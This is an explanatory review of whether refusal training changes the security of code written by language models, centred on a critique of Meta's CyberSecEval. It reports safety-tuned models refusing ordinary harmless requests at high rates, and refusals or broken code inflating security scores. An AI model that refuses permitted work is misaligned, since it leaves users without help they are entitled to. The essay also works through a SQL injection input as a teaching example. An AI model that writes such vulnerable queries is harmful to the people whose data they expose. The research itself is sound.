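# Whether harmlessness training changes the security of the code language models write

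## What harmlessness training covers and how insecure code is measured

A large language model is a program that generates text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Programmers now use these models to write a good deal of their code. Much of that code works, but some of it also has flaws that let an outsider read private data or take over a machine, and the person who asked for the code often cannot tell.

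The companies that offer these models as chat assistants also train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer. That training might lead the models to write safer code, but this has to be tested. The question is muddled because "safe" can describe a model that refuses to help an attacker or a program that an attacker cannot exploit, and both get confused with programming skill.

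### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, has learned from a great deal of public code, including its flaws. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* that open code repositories contain known vulnerabilities and mostly do not enforce secure coding practices. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to follow or refuse requests.

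Next comes instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers so that the model does what users ask. For a request *i* and a desired answer *o*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, write the standard objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(i,o) = -\log P(o \mid i) = -\sum_{t} \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t},\, i)$$

Training lowers this number by raising the probability of each token in the sample answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The formula has no standard of quality apart from the sample, so if the sample answer to a coding request has a security flaw, training makes the flaw more likely along with the rest of the answer.

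Harmlessness training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or to soften its answers to them. The training data usually pairs harmful requests with refusals or safer answers. Developers can fine-tune the model on these pairs directly, or they can give it a better and a worse answer to the same request and train it to favour the better one. One of the baselines in *QA-LIGN* (2025) is typical. It used 1,600 training prompts, all of them harmful. For each prompt, the preferred answer came from Meta's safety-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the rejected answer from an "uncensored" variant of that model.

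Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a fuller and more recent account, for a 501-billion-parameter model with publicly downloadable weights. The company trained a separate safety "teacher" from its pretrained model and later merged it with a teacher for coding and reasoning. The safety teacher's tuning data mixed plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (requests worded to avoid a refusal) and requests that only look harmful. A model with the company's safety policy in its prompt wrote several candidate answers to each request. A judge model removed answers that helped with harmful requests or refused benign ones, and another model rewrote the rest so that their reasoning no longer read like a recital of the policy. Safety examples made up 1.6% of this teacher's tuning set.

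The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. A response passes if it answers a harmless request, or if it refuses or steers away from a harmful one; otherwise it fails.

Under that rule, the quality of an answer doesn't matter, so a model that responds to a harmless coding request with an exploitable program passes. Two years earlier, He and colleagues had made a similar complaint about instruction tuning in general, which they said had reduced toxic language while the security of generated code had received "inadequate attention".

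The stages are also combined in practice, which makes them hard to study separately. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety data, reports almost no refusals from base models and reliable refusals from their instruction-tuned versions. It attributes the change to instruction tuning, because the tuned versions had already learned both to follow requests and to refuse some of them when they were tested. A difference in code security between a base model and the chat model made from it could therefore come from either kind of training.

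Researchers come closer to isolating the effect of harmlessness training with a same-lineage comparison, which uses two versions of one model that differ mainly in one stage of training or one alteration. A useful pair is a safety-tuned model and a refusal-removed model, which is a copy that somebody has altered after release so that it seldom refuses. Less restricted models, which their developers released with little or no harmlessness training or trained to refuse less, are easier to find. Their results are harder to interpret because they usually differ from the models they are compared with in size, data and much else.

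### One database, two requests

Asking a chat model to break into a shop's customer database and copy the contents tests whether it will refuse. A model with harmlessness training should decline and a base model probably will not, but neither response shows how well the model programs.

Now suppose the user is the shop's own programmer, who wants a Python function that queries the database from user input: a visitor types a name into a search box, and the function looks it up. There is nothing here to refuse. The model has to write a query in SQL, the language in which programs address databases, and it can do that by joining the name onto the text of the query:

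```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Or it can write a parameterised query, which leaves a placeholder in the text and hands the name over separately:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Search for Alice, and both functions return Alice's record. But a visitor might type `' OR '1'='1` instead. In the joined version the first quotation mark closes the name early, and the database receives this:

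```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the query returns the whole customer table to the visitor. With the parameterised query, the database searches for a customer whose name is that string and finds none. The attack is called SQL injection, and GitHub's *Leveraging machine learning to find security vulnerabilities* (2022) attributes it to the use of untrusted user data in a query.

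Harmlessness examples cover requests like the thief's, which asks for help stealing a database table. The programmer's request asks for nothing harmful, but one line of the answer lets a visitor steal the same table by entering SQL as a name.

### What each possible answer predicts

Training on thousands of harmful requests might give a model a general tendency to avoid harm, which might extend to coding choices such as whether to build a database query with joined strings or placeholders. If so, among models of the same lineage, the version with harmlessness training should have fewer security flaws in its working programs than the version without it, and a copy with refusal removed should have more than the original.

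Harmlessness training and code security might instead be independent. The training would then change how a model responds to a thief but not the security of the SQL it writes for a programmer, and removing the model's refusals would not change how often its code has flaws. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues come close to this view in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, where they describe code security as "a distinct objective requiring explicit alignment mechanisms". But their evidence comes from successive releases of commercial and open models, not from a test of harmlessness training.

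The remaining possibility is that harmlessness training makes models worse at writing secure code. Ability lost as developers make a model safer is called an alignment tax. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) use the term for the drop in functional performance as security measures intensify, by analogy with safety training for ordinary language. *SecCodePRM* (2026) treats a tax on helpfulness as common in general safety training, and reports that guidance aimed specifically at secure code can avoid it. If harmlessness training does reduce security skill, the version with it should do worse than its sibling, and the copy with refusal removed might recover some of the lost skill.

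If a model writes fewer working programs after harmlessness training but the same share of them are flawed, it has lost general coding skill. Only a rise in that share would point to a loss of security skill in particular. A model could also write fewer working programs but have fewer flaws among those that work, in which case the training would seem to have reduced its general coding skill but made its working code more secure.

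### Weaknesses and how to find them

The joined query is an instance of CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that can leave software or hardware open to attack. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the catalogue and gives each type of mistake, called a weakness, a number. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular program that an attacker can use. The joined query is a vulnerability behind a public search box, but little more than a weakness in a script that an analyst runs on a private laptop with names the analyst has typed in.

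Some weaknesses don't involve hostile input. He and colleagues describe two Python functions that generate an encryption key and differ in a single number. One makes a 2,048-bit key, the recommended minimum, and the other makes a 1,024-bit key, which is too short (CWE-326, inadequate encryption strength). Both run and return a key, so a test of whether the function works would pass either of them.

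An easy way to look for weaknesses is to use a static analyser, which searches for insecure patterns in code without running it. Bandit checks the structure of a Python program against a set of known bad constructions. GitHub's CodeQL can trace data from where it enters a program, such as a web form, to where it could do damage, such as a SQL query. Most early benchmarks of generated code relied on tools like these, and Meta's benchmark, CyberSecEval, has its own static detector.

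Static analysis tools such as CodeQL and Bandit miss many weaknesses. In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 130 Python prompts, each targeting one type of weakness, and checked each resulting program for that type alone. CodeQL flagged 24 of the 130 programs (18.46%) and Bandit flagged 14, while the two researchers found the targeted weakness in 96 (73.84%) by manual inspection. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*, a review of the field by Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), cites the CodeQL and manual inspection percentages.

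Siddiq and Santos made the prompts from examples of insecure code, so the 74% is not a rate for everyday programming. The important result is the gap between 24 and 96, especially since 36 of the prompts came from CodeQL's own documentation, which if anything should have helped CodeQL.

Later estimates of the share of vulnerabilities that static analysers miss vary widely. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) finds that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code, a much lower figure. Its example also shows that the labels are debatable. The task is to run a backup script that the user supplies, and the program runs it without checking the contents. The paper counts this as command injection (CWE-78), but it could equally be seen as doing what the task asked. At the other extreme, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM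 Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tests Bandit and a similar tool, Semgrep, on a benchmark where many of the weaknesses leave no recognisable pattern in the code. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

A tool that undercounts flaws can still be used to compare two models if it misses the same proportion of flaws in each model's code. Siddiq and Santos also tested an open model called InCoder, and all three methods gave Copilot a higher count than InCoder: 24 against 20 for CodeQL, 14 against 12 for Bandit, and 96 against 88 by hand. The comparison becomes unreliable when the proportions differ. Peng and colleagues show that a CodeQL rule for unsafe checks on web addresses recognises a few common ways of writing the check, so a slight change to the code can remove the alert while leaving the code just as insecure. Training that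 changed only a model's coding style could therefore appear to improve security.

Lunghi and colleagues fed analyser alerts back to models during code generation. On one benchmark, working programs without alerts became significantly more common in all 12 comparisons. But when they used a language model as an independent judge of security, after validating its verdicts against human labels, they confirmed a significant gain in only 2 of the 12.

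The alternative is a security test, which runs the code on an attack input and checks whether it behaves safely. For the database function, a test could pass in `' OR '1'='1` as the name and check that no records come back. The result depends on how the code behaves, however the query is written. CWEval, a benchmark of short coding tasks by Peng and colleagues, uses tests of this kind. Depending on the weakness, they check whether a program hangs, reads memory it should not, or damages stored data. Each task comes with a working, secure reference solution and at least one that works but is insecure, which shows that a programmer could make the security mistake but can also avoid it.

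Security tests catch only the attacks that their writers thought of, so a program rated secure in a study based on them has only passed those tests. Tests also take far more work to write than a scan takes to run, so the benchmarks are small. Researchers have not settled on one method. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that studies of secure code generation use incompatible datasets and analysers, so the gains they report cannot be compared. If one study finds a flaw rate of 40% and another finds 30%, the difference may come entirely from the choice of tool.

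### Scores for code that works and is secure

A model rarely writes the same program twice, so researchers ask it for several attempts at each task. Suppose it makes *n* attempts at a task, of which *p* work and *b* both work and pass the security test. Peng and colleagues define func@k as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works, and func-sec@k as the chance that at least one of *k* both works and passes the security test. For a single task,

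$$\text{func@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-p}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{func-sec@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-b}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. The fraction in each formula is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, all fail. With *k* = 1 the formulas reduce to *p/n* and *b/n*.

Cannavale and colleagues add two measures. The functionality-security gap is the difference between the two scores:

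$$\text{gap}(k) = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k$$

The conditional vulnerability rate, or CVR, is the share of working programs that fail the security test. Since *b* of the *p* working programs pass it,

$$\text{CVR} = 1 - \frac{b}{p}$$

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which six work and two of those six are secure. With one attempt allowed, func@1 is 0.60 and func-sec@1 is 0.20, a gap of 0.40. With five allowed, func@5 is 1, because only four attempts failed and any five must include one that works. Func-sec@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78, so the gap shrinks to 0.22. The conditional vulnerability rate is two thirds in both cases, because four of the six working programs are insecure. The gap at *k* = 1 describes what programmers get if they accept the first suggestion, while the gap at a high *k* is closer to a measure of whether the model can produce a secure solution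 at all.

At *k* = 1 the gap equals func@1 multiplied by the conditional vulnerability rate. It can therefore fall either because fewer of the working programs are vulnerable or because fewer programs work. If a model starts refusing coding requests, its gap shrinks even if the code it still writes is no more secure.

### Refusals and broken code that count as clean

Two hypothetical models receive the same 100 coding prompts. Model A refuses none and writes 90 working programs, 60 of them secure. Model B refuses 30 and writes 65 working programs, 50 of them secure.

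| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0 | 30 |
| Broken code | 10 | 5 |
| Working but insecure | 30 | 15 |
| Working and secure | 60 | 50 |
| Score if refusals and broken code count as clean | 70% | 85% |
| func-sec@1 | 60% | 50% |
| Gap at *k* = 1 | 30 points | 15 points |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 33% | 23% |

If everything without a working flaw counts as clean, B scores 85% and A scores 70%. But A produces ten more programs than B that a customer could safely use.

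Broken code inflates security scores in real studies too. Dai and colleagues show a program that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a coding model, wrote to create some files. The program worked but had a path-traversal flaw, which lets input reach files outside the intended folder. They then applied a method for making generated code more secure, and the new version contained only the import lines and the function's header. It would pass any security check because it did nothing.

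Ji and colleagues asked five models for C programs and ran the results through a formal checker, keeping separate categories for code that the checker could not process. On average, the checker found a bug in about 48% of the programs and passed about 30%. The rest did not compile or produced some other error. If Ji and colleagues had counted every program without a detected bug as secure, the share of secure programs would have been about 52% instead of 30%.

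Even code that runs can go untested. One benchmark in the study by Lunghi and colleagues attacks a live web server, and its tasks require the server to accept outside connections. Semgrep has a rule against that setting. Models that followed the alert cut the server off from the network, so the attacks could no longer reach it. The attack rate fell, although the code was no more secure.

For reasons like these, the main outcome in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) is whether the same program passes both the functional and the security tests. Under this strict measure, a program that fails one minor functional test scores the same as an empty one. Dai and colleagues offer a softer score, in which an insecure program gets zero and a secure one gets a score that rises steeply with the share of functional tests it passes. A secure program that passes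 half of them scores about 0.38 out of 1.

Refusals need particular scrutiny here because harmlessness training produces them. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned two small models on harmful prompts alone, and they then refused 32–55% of plainly benign prompts. Mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble attacks reduced this to 14–19%. Developers of larger models work hard to avoid such refusals but do not eliminate them. In Reflection AI's own safety evaluation, Beam complied with 81.5% of harmless requests. Those requests were not everyday coding prompts, which should draw far fewer refusals, but a coding benchmark full of passwords and shell commands could still trigger some. Peng and colleagues kept their task descriptions simple partly so that a failure to understand the task would not be mistaken for a refusal, or the reverse.

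The conditional vulnerability rate excludes refusals and broken code, and in the table it is lower for B (23%) than for A (33%). This difference may come from the prompts B refused rather than from more careful programming. If the 30 prompts B refused were the ones most likely to lead to insecure code, A might have written 25 working programs for them, only 10 of them secure. On the other 70 prompts, A would then have written 65 working programs, 50 of them secure, which is exactly B's record. The two models would have programmed equally well on the prompts they both answered, and B's lower rate would come entirely from its refusals. To distinguish this case from more careful programming, a study has to report refusals separately and compare the models on the prompts both answered.

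## Meta's CyberSecEval and its finding that better coders scored worse

Meta released CyberSecEval in December 2023 as a free set of tests for models used as coding assistants. One part measures how often a model writes insecure code for ordinary requests like the shop programmer's, and another measures how often it helps with attacks like the thief's. Meta ran both parts on the same seven models, but the models differed in too many other ways for the results to show whether those that refuse attackers also write safer code. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) also reported in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* that the models that were better at coding suggested insecure code more often, which complicates any later comparison.

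### How Meta built the tests

The insecure-code tests rely at every stage on Meta's own static analyser, the Insecure Code Detector. It has 189 rules for 50 types of weakness in eight languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. Some rules are plain text patterns, and others use Semgrep or weggli, a similar tool for C and C++. The detector can scan code fragments that would not compile, which is useful because models often leave a function unfinished.

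The rules flag insecure practices, not specific vulnerabilities. One example in the paper is `strcpy()`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits in the space set aside for it, so an overlong input can overwrite adjacent memory. If the programmer has already checked the length, the call is harmless, but a rule that matches the function's name will still flag it.

Meta first ran the detector over a large body of open-source code and made two kinds of prompt from the lines it flagged. An autocomplete prompt consists of the ten lines before a flagged line, and the model under test has to continue them. For an instruction prompt, a language model turned the flagged line and the code around it into a request in English, and the model under test has to write code that meets the request. The detector then scans the code the tested model wrote.

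A test counts as passed if the detector finds nothing. For *N* tests, with the indicator equal to 1 when test *k* passes and 0 when it fails,

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}_k$$

The paper defines this rate for the autocomplete tests, the instruction tests and both together. Refusals and empty answers count as passes, which distorts the rate.

Bhatt and colleagues saw that a model could do well by writing unusable code, so they reported a code-quality score alongside the pass rate. They calculated it without running the code, using BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many words and short runs of words two texts share. Meta's documentation, in a copy on the code-hosting site OpenI, describes the score as measuring how closely the model's output matches the original code behind the test.

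### What the models scored

The seven models, from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family, suggested insecure code in 30% of the tests on average. Models with higher BLEU scores generally passed fewer tests, on both kinds of prompt. The paper singles out CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which it calls the most capable coding model tested, for passing only 75% of the time. That example fits the pattern poorly, because the average pass rate was 70%.

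The paper gives most results for individual models only in charts, but Meta published counts for four models in a data file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The file covers 1,916 prompts of each kind. The percentages below are based on total counts across the eight languages, and the BLEU scores are unweighted averages of the scores for each language.

| Model | Flagged, autocomplete | Flagged, instruction | BLEU, autocomplete | BLEU, instruction |
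|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B-Instruct | 24.2% | 35.1% | 14.3 | 11.8 |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 27.2% | 37.5% | 15.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.5% | 38.9% | 16.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4 | 36.5% | 40.1% | 21.5 | 13.0 |

The models rank in the same order in all four columns, so the pattern appears in the raw counts. It is much stronger for autocomplete, where GPT-4 has the highest flagged rate in all eight languages and the models' overall rates span 12 percentage points. On the instruction tests the overall rates span 5 points, and GPT-4 has the highest rate in only five languages and the lowest of the four models in C#. Models next to each other in the ranking differ by 1.3 to 2.4 points on the instruction tests, which chance could easily produce with this many prompts. The 5-point difference between the highest and lowest rates is harder to attribute to chance.

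These counts don't quite match the paper. In the file, CodeLlama-34B passes 73% of the autocomplete tests and 68% of all tests. The paper gives 75%, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs. Meta's *CyberSecEval Leaderboard*, the public page that displays the file, calculates its "insecure code test pass rate" from the autocomplete tests alone, where the pattern is steeper.

The paper also reports that models tended to write less secure code in the programming languages they were more competent in. The four models in the file don't show this pattern for autocomplete. Python has the lowest average BLEU score of the eight languages and the highest flagged rate (39%), while C# has the second-highest BLEU score and the lowest flagged rate (20%). BLEU may not be comparable between languages, since some have more easily predicted boilerplate, but that is equally a problem for the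 paper's claim.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

To check the detector, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model answers per language by hand. They found a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the answers the detector flagged were insecure. Recall, the share of insecure answers that it flagged, was 79%. Many toolmakers don't publish both figures. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analysers for security, found 43 papers that reported precision and 39 that reported recall, while in 182 the only statistic showing that a tool worked was a count of the vulnerabilities it detected.

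With the two figures one can estimate how much insecure code there really was. Flagged answers multiplied by precision gives the insecure answers that the detector caught, and so does all insecure answers multiplied by recall. Setting the two equal gives

$$\text{insecure} = \text{flagged} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = 25\% \times \frac{0.96}{0.79} \approx 30\%$$

for CodeLlama-34B, of whose answers the detector flagged 25% according to the paper. The same correction raises the seven-model average from 30% to about 36%. Both results are rough, because the recall figure comes from about 400 labelled answers, of which perhaps a third were insecure, and could be off by several points.

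The correction preserves the ranking only if recall is the same for every model. Suppose GPT-4 and CodeLlama-13B wrote equally insecure code for the instruction prompts, but the detector caught 85% of GPT-4's insecure answers and 74% of CodeLlama-13B's. That difference would produce the whole 5-point gap in the table. Producing the autocomplete gap would require a far larger difference, such as 95% against 63%, so uneven recall is unlikely to explain all of it.

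Recall might be higher for the better models, because every test began with a line that the detector had flagged, and a model that reproduces the line is almost certain to be caught. A weaker model may make a different mistake, which the detector may have no rule for. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) points out that even CodeQL can miss flaws whose detection requires precise reasoning about a program's paths, values or behaviour at run time. Meta published recall overall and for each language but not for each model, so nobody can check from its figures whether recall was higher for the better models.

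### How much of the pattern comes from the test

The code-quality score has a similar problem. BLEU scores are higher when a model's output matches the original code, but the test cases were built from code flagged as insecure. Suppose the detector had found the shop's joined SQL query in an open-source project. Given the ten preceding lines, a model would get full marks for quality by reproducing that query, which fails the security test. It would lose marks for writing the parameterised query, which passes the test and which any competent reviewer would prefer.

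A model that predicted the original code perfectly would get the highest possible BLEU score and fail every autocomplete test. BLEU and the pass rate should therefore correlate negatively to some extent, whatever the models' security skills. This inference rests on the benchmark's design rather than on a measurement, and the paper doesn't separate this effect from any real link between coding ability and insecure code.

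Memorisation could add to the effect. Bhatt and colleagues note as a limitation that models may have been trained on the open-source code behind the tests. A model that had memorised a file would reproduce the insecure line that came next, which would raise both its BLEU score and its flagged rate.

The argument has limits, because the insecure line is often a small part of what a model writes, and BLEU scores the whole answer. The ranking in the table also doesn't depend on BLEU. GPT-4 was a better programmer than a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama by almost any standard of 2023, and its code was still flagged more often. A quality score based on running the code would probably have put these two models in the same order.

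But even with a perfect measure of quality, the autocomplete test would penalise good prediction, since every prompt leads up to an insecure line. GPT-4 was more likely than the other models to continue insecure code much as its author had. That is a real risk for programmers who use autocomplete in old projects full of insecure code, but it is less evidence of what GPT-4 writes when someone asks for a function.

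The instruction tests come closer to that situation because the model isn't given the original code. The pattern is weaker in these tests but still present, so copying from context can't be the whole explanation. However, the instructions may also be flawed. The model that wrote them was given the insecure line, and if its description named the risky function or method, a model that follows instructions well would use it, while one that follows them badly could pass by doing something else.

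Bhatt and colleagues speculate instead that the better a model learns patterns from its training data, the more likely it is to learn the insecure practices in that data too. This explanation fits the autocomplete results and how base models learn from public code. But both it and the objection about the test predict that better predictors will fail more often on prompts taken from insecure code. Distinguishing between them would require tasks that were not derived from insecure code, with separate tests of whether the answers work and whether they are secure.

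Other researchers have criticised the benchmark on related grounds. *SecCodePLT* (2024), a rival benchmark, combines expert-checked examples with automatic generation and includes test cases, so it can run the code instead of only scanning it. It reports better results than CyberSecEval on "security relevance", roughly how relevant the prompts are to the weakness they are meant to test. Ji and colleagues thought too little information about the models was public to tell whether better-performing ones really produce more insecure code.

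This pattern matters mainly because a difference in coding ability could be mistaken for an effect of harmlessness training. If stronger coders fail this kind of test more often for any reason, a weak model with no harmlessness training could appear to write more secure code than a strong model with a lot of it. A fair comparison has to hold coding ability fixed.

### Helping attackers, and Llama 2 against Code Llama

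For the separate attack-help tests, security professionals at Meta wrote openings such as "As a security tester", forms of request, and descriptions of techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They combined these fragments into requests, which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rewrote for variety. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories of attack. Another language model judged whether each answer would help an attacker.

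On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests according to the paper's summary, or 52% according to its body. They complied least with requests for ways to hide on a compromised system or run an attacker's code there, and more with requests for things that have innocent uses, such as finding machines on a network.

Code Llama models complied more often than Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues guessed that this was partly because the Code Llama models were better at coding and partly because they might have had less "safety conditioning", meaning harmlessness training. Coding ability matters because the paper counts an answer as help only if it contributes significantly to the task. A model that is willing to assist an attacker but writes useless code counts as not complying, so the compliance rate depends on both willingness and skill.

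Comparing Code Llama with Llama 2 doesn't show whether harmlessness training makes code safer, because the two families differ in coding experience as well as in whatever safety training they had. Code Llama may have had less harmlessness training, it helped attackers more, and as the stronger coder it belongs on the side of the pattern with more insecure code. But Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on a great deal of code. Even if harmlessness training had no effect on code, the extra training on public code would be expected to make Code Llama better at reproducing insecure lines, and so to raise its flagged rate.

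The comparison is also complicated by other differences between the two families, which Meta released in different sizes and the developers tuned on different examples. It also matters which versions of Llama 2 Meta tested, but the paper names only the family. The four models in the data file all had instruction tuning, but Llama 2 isn't among them. The example commands in Meta's documentation on OpenI include both a chat version, Llama-2-13b-chat, and a plain Llama-2-7b. A chat version may have passed some tests by refusing, and the insecure-code results don't count refusals separately.

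The GPT models show the opposite pattern. A later Hugging Face file has attack-help results for the same four models as the table above. For requests about finding targets on a network, CodeLlama-13B complied 56% of the time, CodeLlama-34B 50%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 49% and GPT-4 40%. The less often a model complied, the more often it wrote insecure code. Concluding from this that training a model to refuse makes its code less secure would be no better founded than the conclusion from Llama 2 and Code Llama, because GPT-4 was also the strongest coder of the four, and its developer and training data were different from those of the CodeLlama models.

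### Later versions of the benchmark

Meta published a second version, *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), in April 2024. Bhatt and colleagues left the insecure-code tests unchanged and did not discuss their results, referring readers to the first paper instead. They repeated the attack-help tests on a partly different set of models, and average compliance fell from 52% to 28%. Much of the drop came from outright refusals, which they thought unlikely without specific safety conditioning. When they recalled Code Llama's higher compliance in the first study, they mentioned only its coding ability and no longer its safety conditioning.

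The insecure-code file has no entry for CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, the newest Code Llama model in that study. This model refused attack requests about as often as the leading general models. It also refused 70% of a set of harmless requests that merely sounded like attacks, whereas several other models refused fewer than 15%. Comparing its code with that of the smaller Code Llama models might have given a first hint of whether models that refuse more also write more secure code, though the difference in size would have complicated the comparison.

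The two meanings of "safe" are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's blog post about the new version, *CyberSecEval 2*, notes that the gap between code-specialised and general models had narrowed, and takes this to mean that code-specialised models were "catching up in terms of security". But that gap was in how often the models refused to help attackers, and did not concern flaws in the code they wrote for other people.

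The insecure-code tests returned in July 2024, when Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, applied them to Meta's Llama 3 models. The detector flagged the following shares of answers from the largest, with 405 billion parameters, and from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo:

| Model | Flagged, autocomplete | Flagged, instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 30.55% | 38.57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.84% | 35.24% |

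The paper calls the Llama model's autocomplete result the less insecure of the two, but the model's figure is slightly higher. The difference is too small to matter.

Wan and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced a smaller share of insecure code than the 405-billion-parameter model. They concluded that the earlier pattern had held, this time describing it as larger models writing more insecure code. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Llama and GPT because the Llama 3 models have more of their training in common. The same objection still applies, because the larger model should also be better at predicting what follows ten lines of insecure code.

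The link between better coding and more insecure suggestions looks weaker across model families. In Meta's data file, the original GPT-4 had flagged rates of 36.5% and 40.1% on the two kinds of prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model that is probably not a much weaker coder, had rates 5 to 7 points lower. Part of that drop could be due to differences in settings or in how Meta averaged the results, since either may have changed between runs. But if better coding always brought more insecure suggestions, GPT-4 Turbo's rates should have been at least as high as GPT-4's.

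The three versions together also give weak evidence that learning to refuse attackers does not strongly carry over to writing secure code. The average rate at which models helped attackers roughly halved between December 2023 and April 2024. Yet the flagged rate for autocomplete was about 30% for the leading models of July 2024, close to the seven-model average in the first study. However, each version tested different models, and stronger coding ability could have raised the flagged rate while harmlessness training lowered it.

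To reduce insecure code, Meta recommends Code Shield, a filter that runs the Insecure Code Detector on a model's output and can block what it flags, without changing the model. Code Shield uses the same rules as CyberSecEval's scoring, so almost any model behind it should score very well on the benchmark. The detector misses about a fifth of insecure answers, by Meta's recall figure, and these would still reach the user. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the tests cover obviously insecure practices and not subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic.

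Tests by others have not shown insecure code becoming steadily more common as models improve. For example, the *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), from the security company Veracode, found known vulnerabilities in roughly 44% of coding tasks, close to the rate in the first report of the series.

Meta could have tested the effect of harmlessness training much better. For their experiments on phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware), Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 so that safety tuning would not hide what the models could do. They could have run the insecure-code tests on a helpful-only version and the safety-tuned release of the same size. This would have compared two versions of Llama 3 whose coding abilities were much closer than those of Llama 2 and Code Llama. The insecure-code results in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* do not include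 this comparison.

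## Whether newer and stronger models write more secure code

The slogan "stronger is not safer" can mean that stronger models write less secure code, that their security improves more slowly than their ability to write working code, or that an upgrade can bring back flaws an earlier version had avoided. Studies that run the code mostly contradict the first claim, which Meta's results seemed to support. Whether security improves more slowly than the ability to write working code depends on the model family and the measure. Good evidence shows that upgrades can bring back old flaws, but it comes from a small number of tasks.

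### Whether stronger models write less secure code

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI researchers Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether larger models write more secure code. They used several sizes of Codex, a base model for code that shares its name with OpenAI's current coding agent. They asked for code that creates RSA keys or sets up AES encryption, two standard forms of cryptography, and collected about 30,000 samples. They counted a sample as clearly insecure if its RSA key was shorter than 2,048 bits or if its AES code used ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns.

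Codex models of every size frequently chose insecure cryptographic settings, with no robust trend across a tenfold range of sizes. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that insecure code was an "alignment issue", since larger models did not clearly write less of it. They removed samples they expected to crash, because models of different sizes differ in how often their code runs. This largely avoids counting broken code as secure, but the comparison covers only two cryptographic settings.

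Stronger models did look worse in a later comparison. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, gave eight models Python tasks from three benchmarks and used CodeQL to look for the weakness that each task targeted. These are the shares of programs flagged for five of the models:

| Model | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.8% | 19.0% | 12.8% |
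| CodeLlama-34B | 6.0% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 4.0% | 24.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.7% | 12.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 25.6% | 17.1% |

On the 1,071 SecCodePLT tasks, GPT-4o had the highest rate of the eight models and StarCoder2-15B, an open coding model, had the lowest. GPT-4o is much better at programming than StarCoder2. It solves 90.2% of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, while StarCoder2 solves 46.3%.

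Broken code could count as secure in this comparison, because Yan and colleagues ran no functional tests and reported flagged programs as a share of all programs. This probably made StarCoder2 look more secure, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference from GPT-4o. To do so, StarCoder2 would have to write working code only about a quarter as often as GPT-4o, assuming that the two models' working programs were equally flawed and that CodeQL never flagged a broken one. StarCoder2 wrote working code about half as often as GPT-4o on HumanEval, and about three quarters as often on BigCodeBench, a harder set of problems.

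The flaws CodeQL missed may matter more. According to Yan and colleagues, the developers of SecCodePLT found vulnerabilities in 40% to 65% of the code from the four models they tested, whereas CodeQL flagged the targeted weakness in 4% to 15% of the programs here. The two studies tested different models, but a gap that large suggests CodeQL missed most of the flaws. If so, modest differences in which flaws it caught could reverse the ranking.

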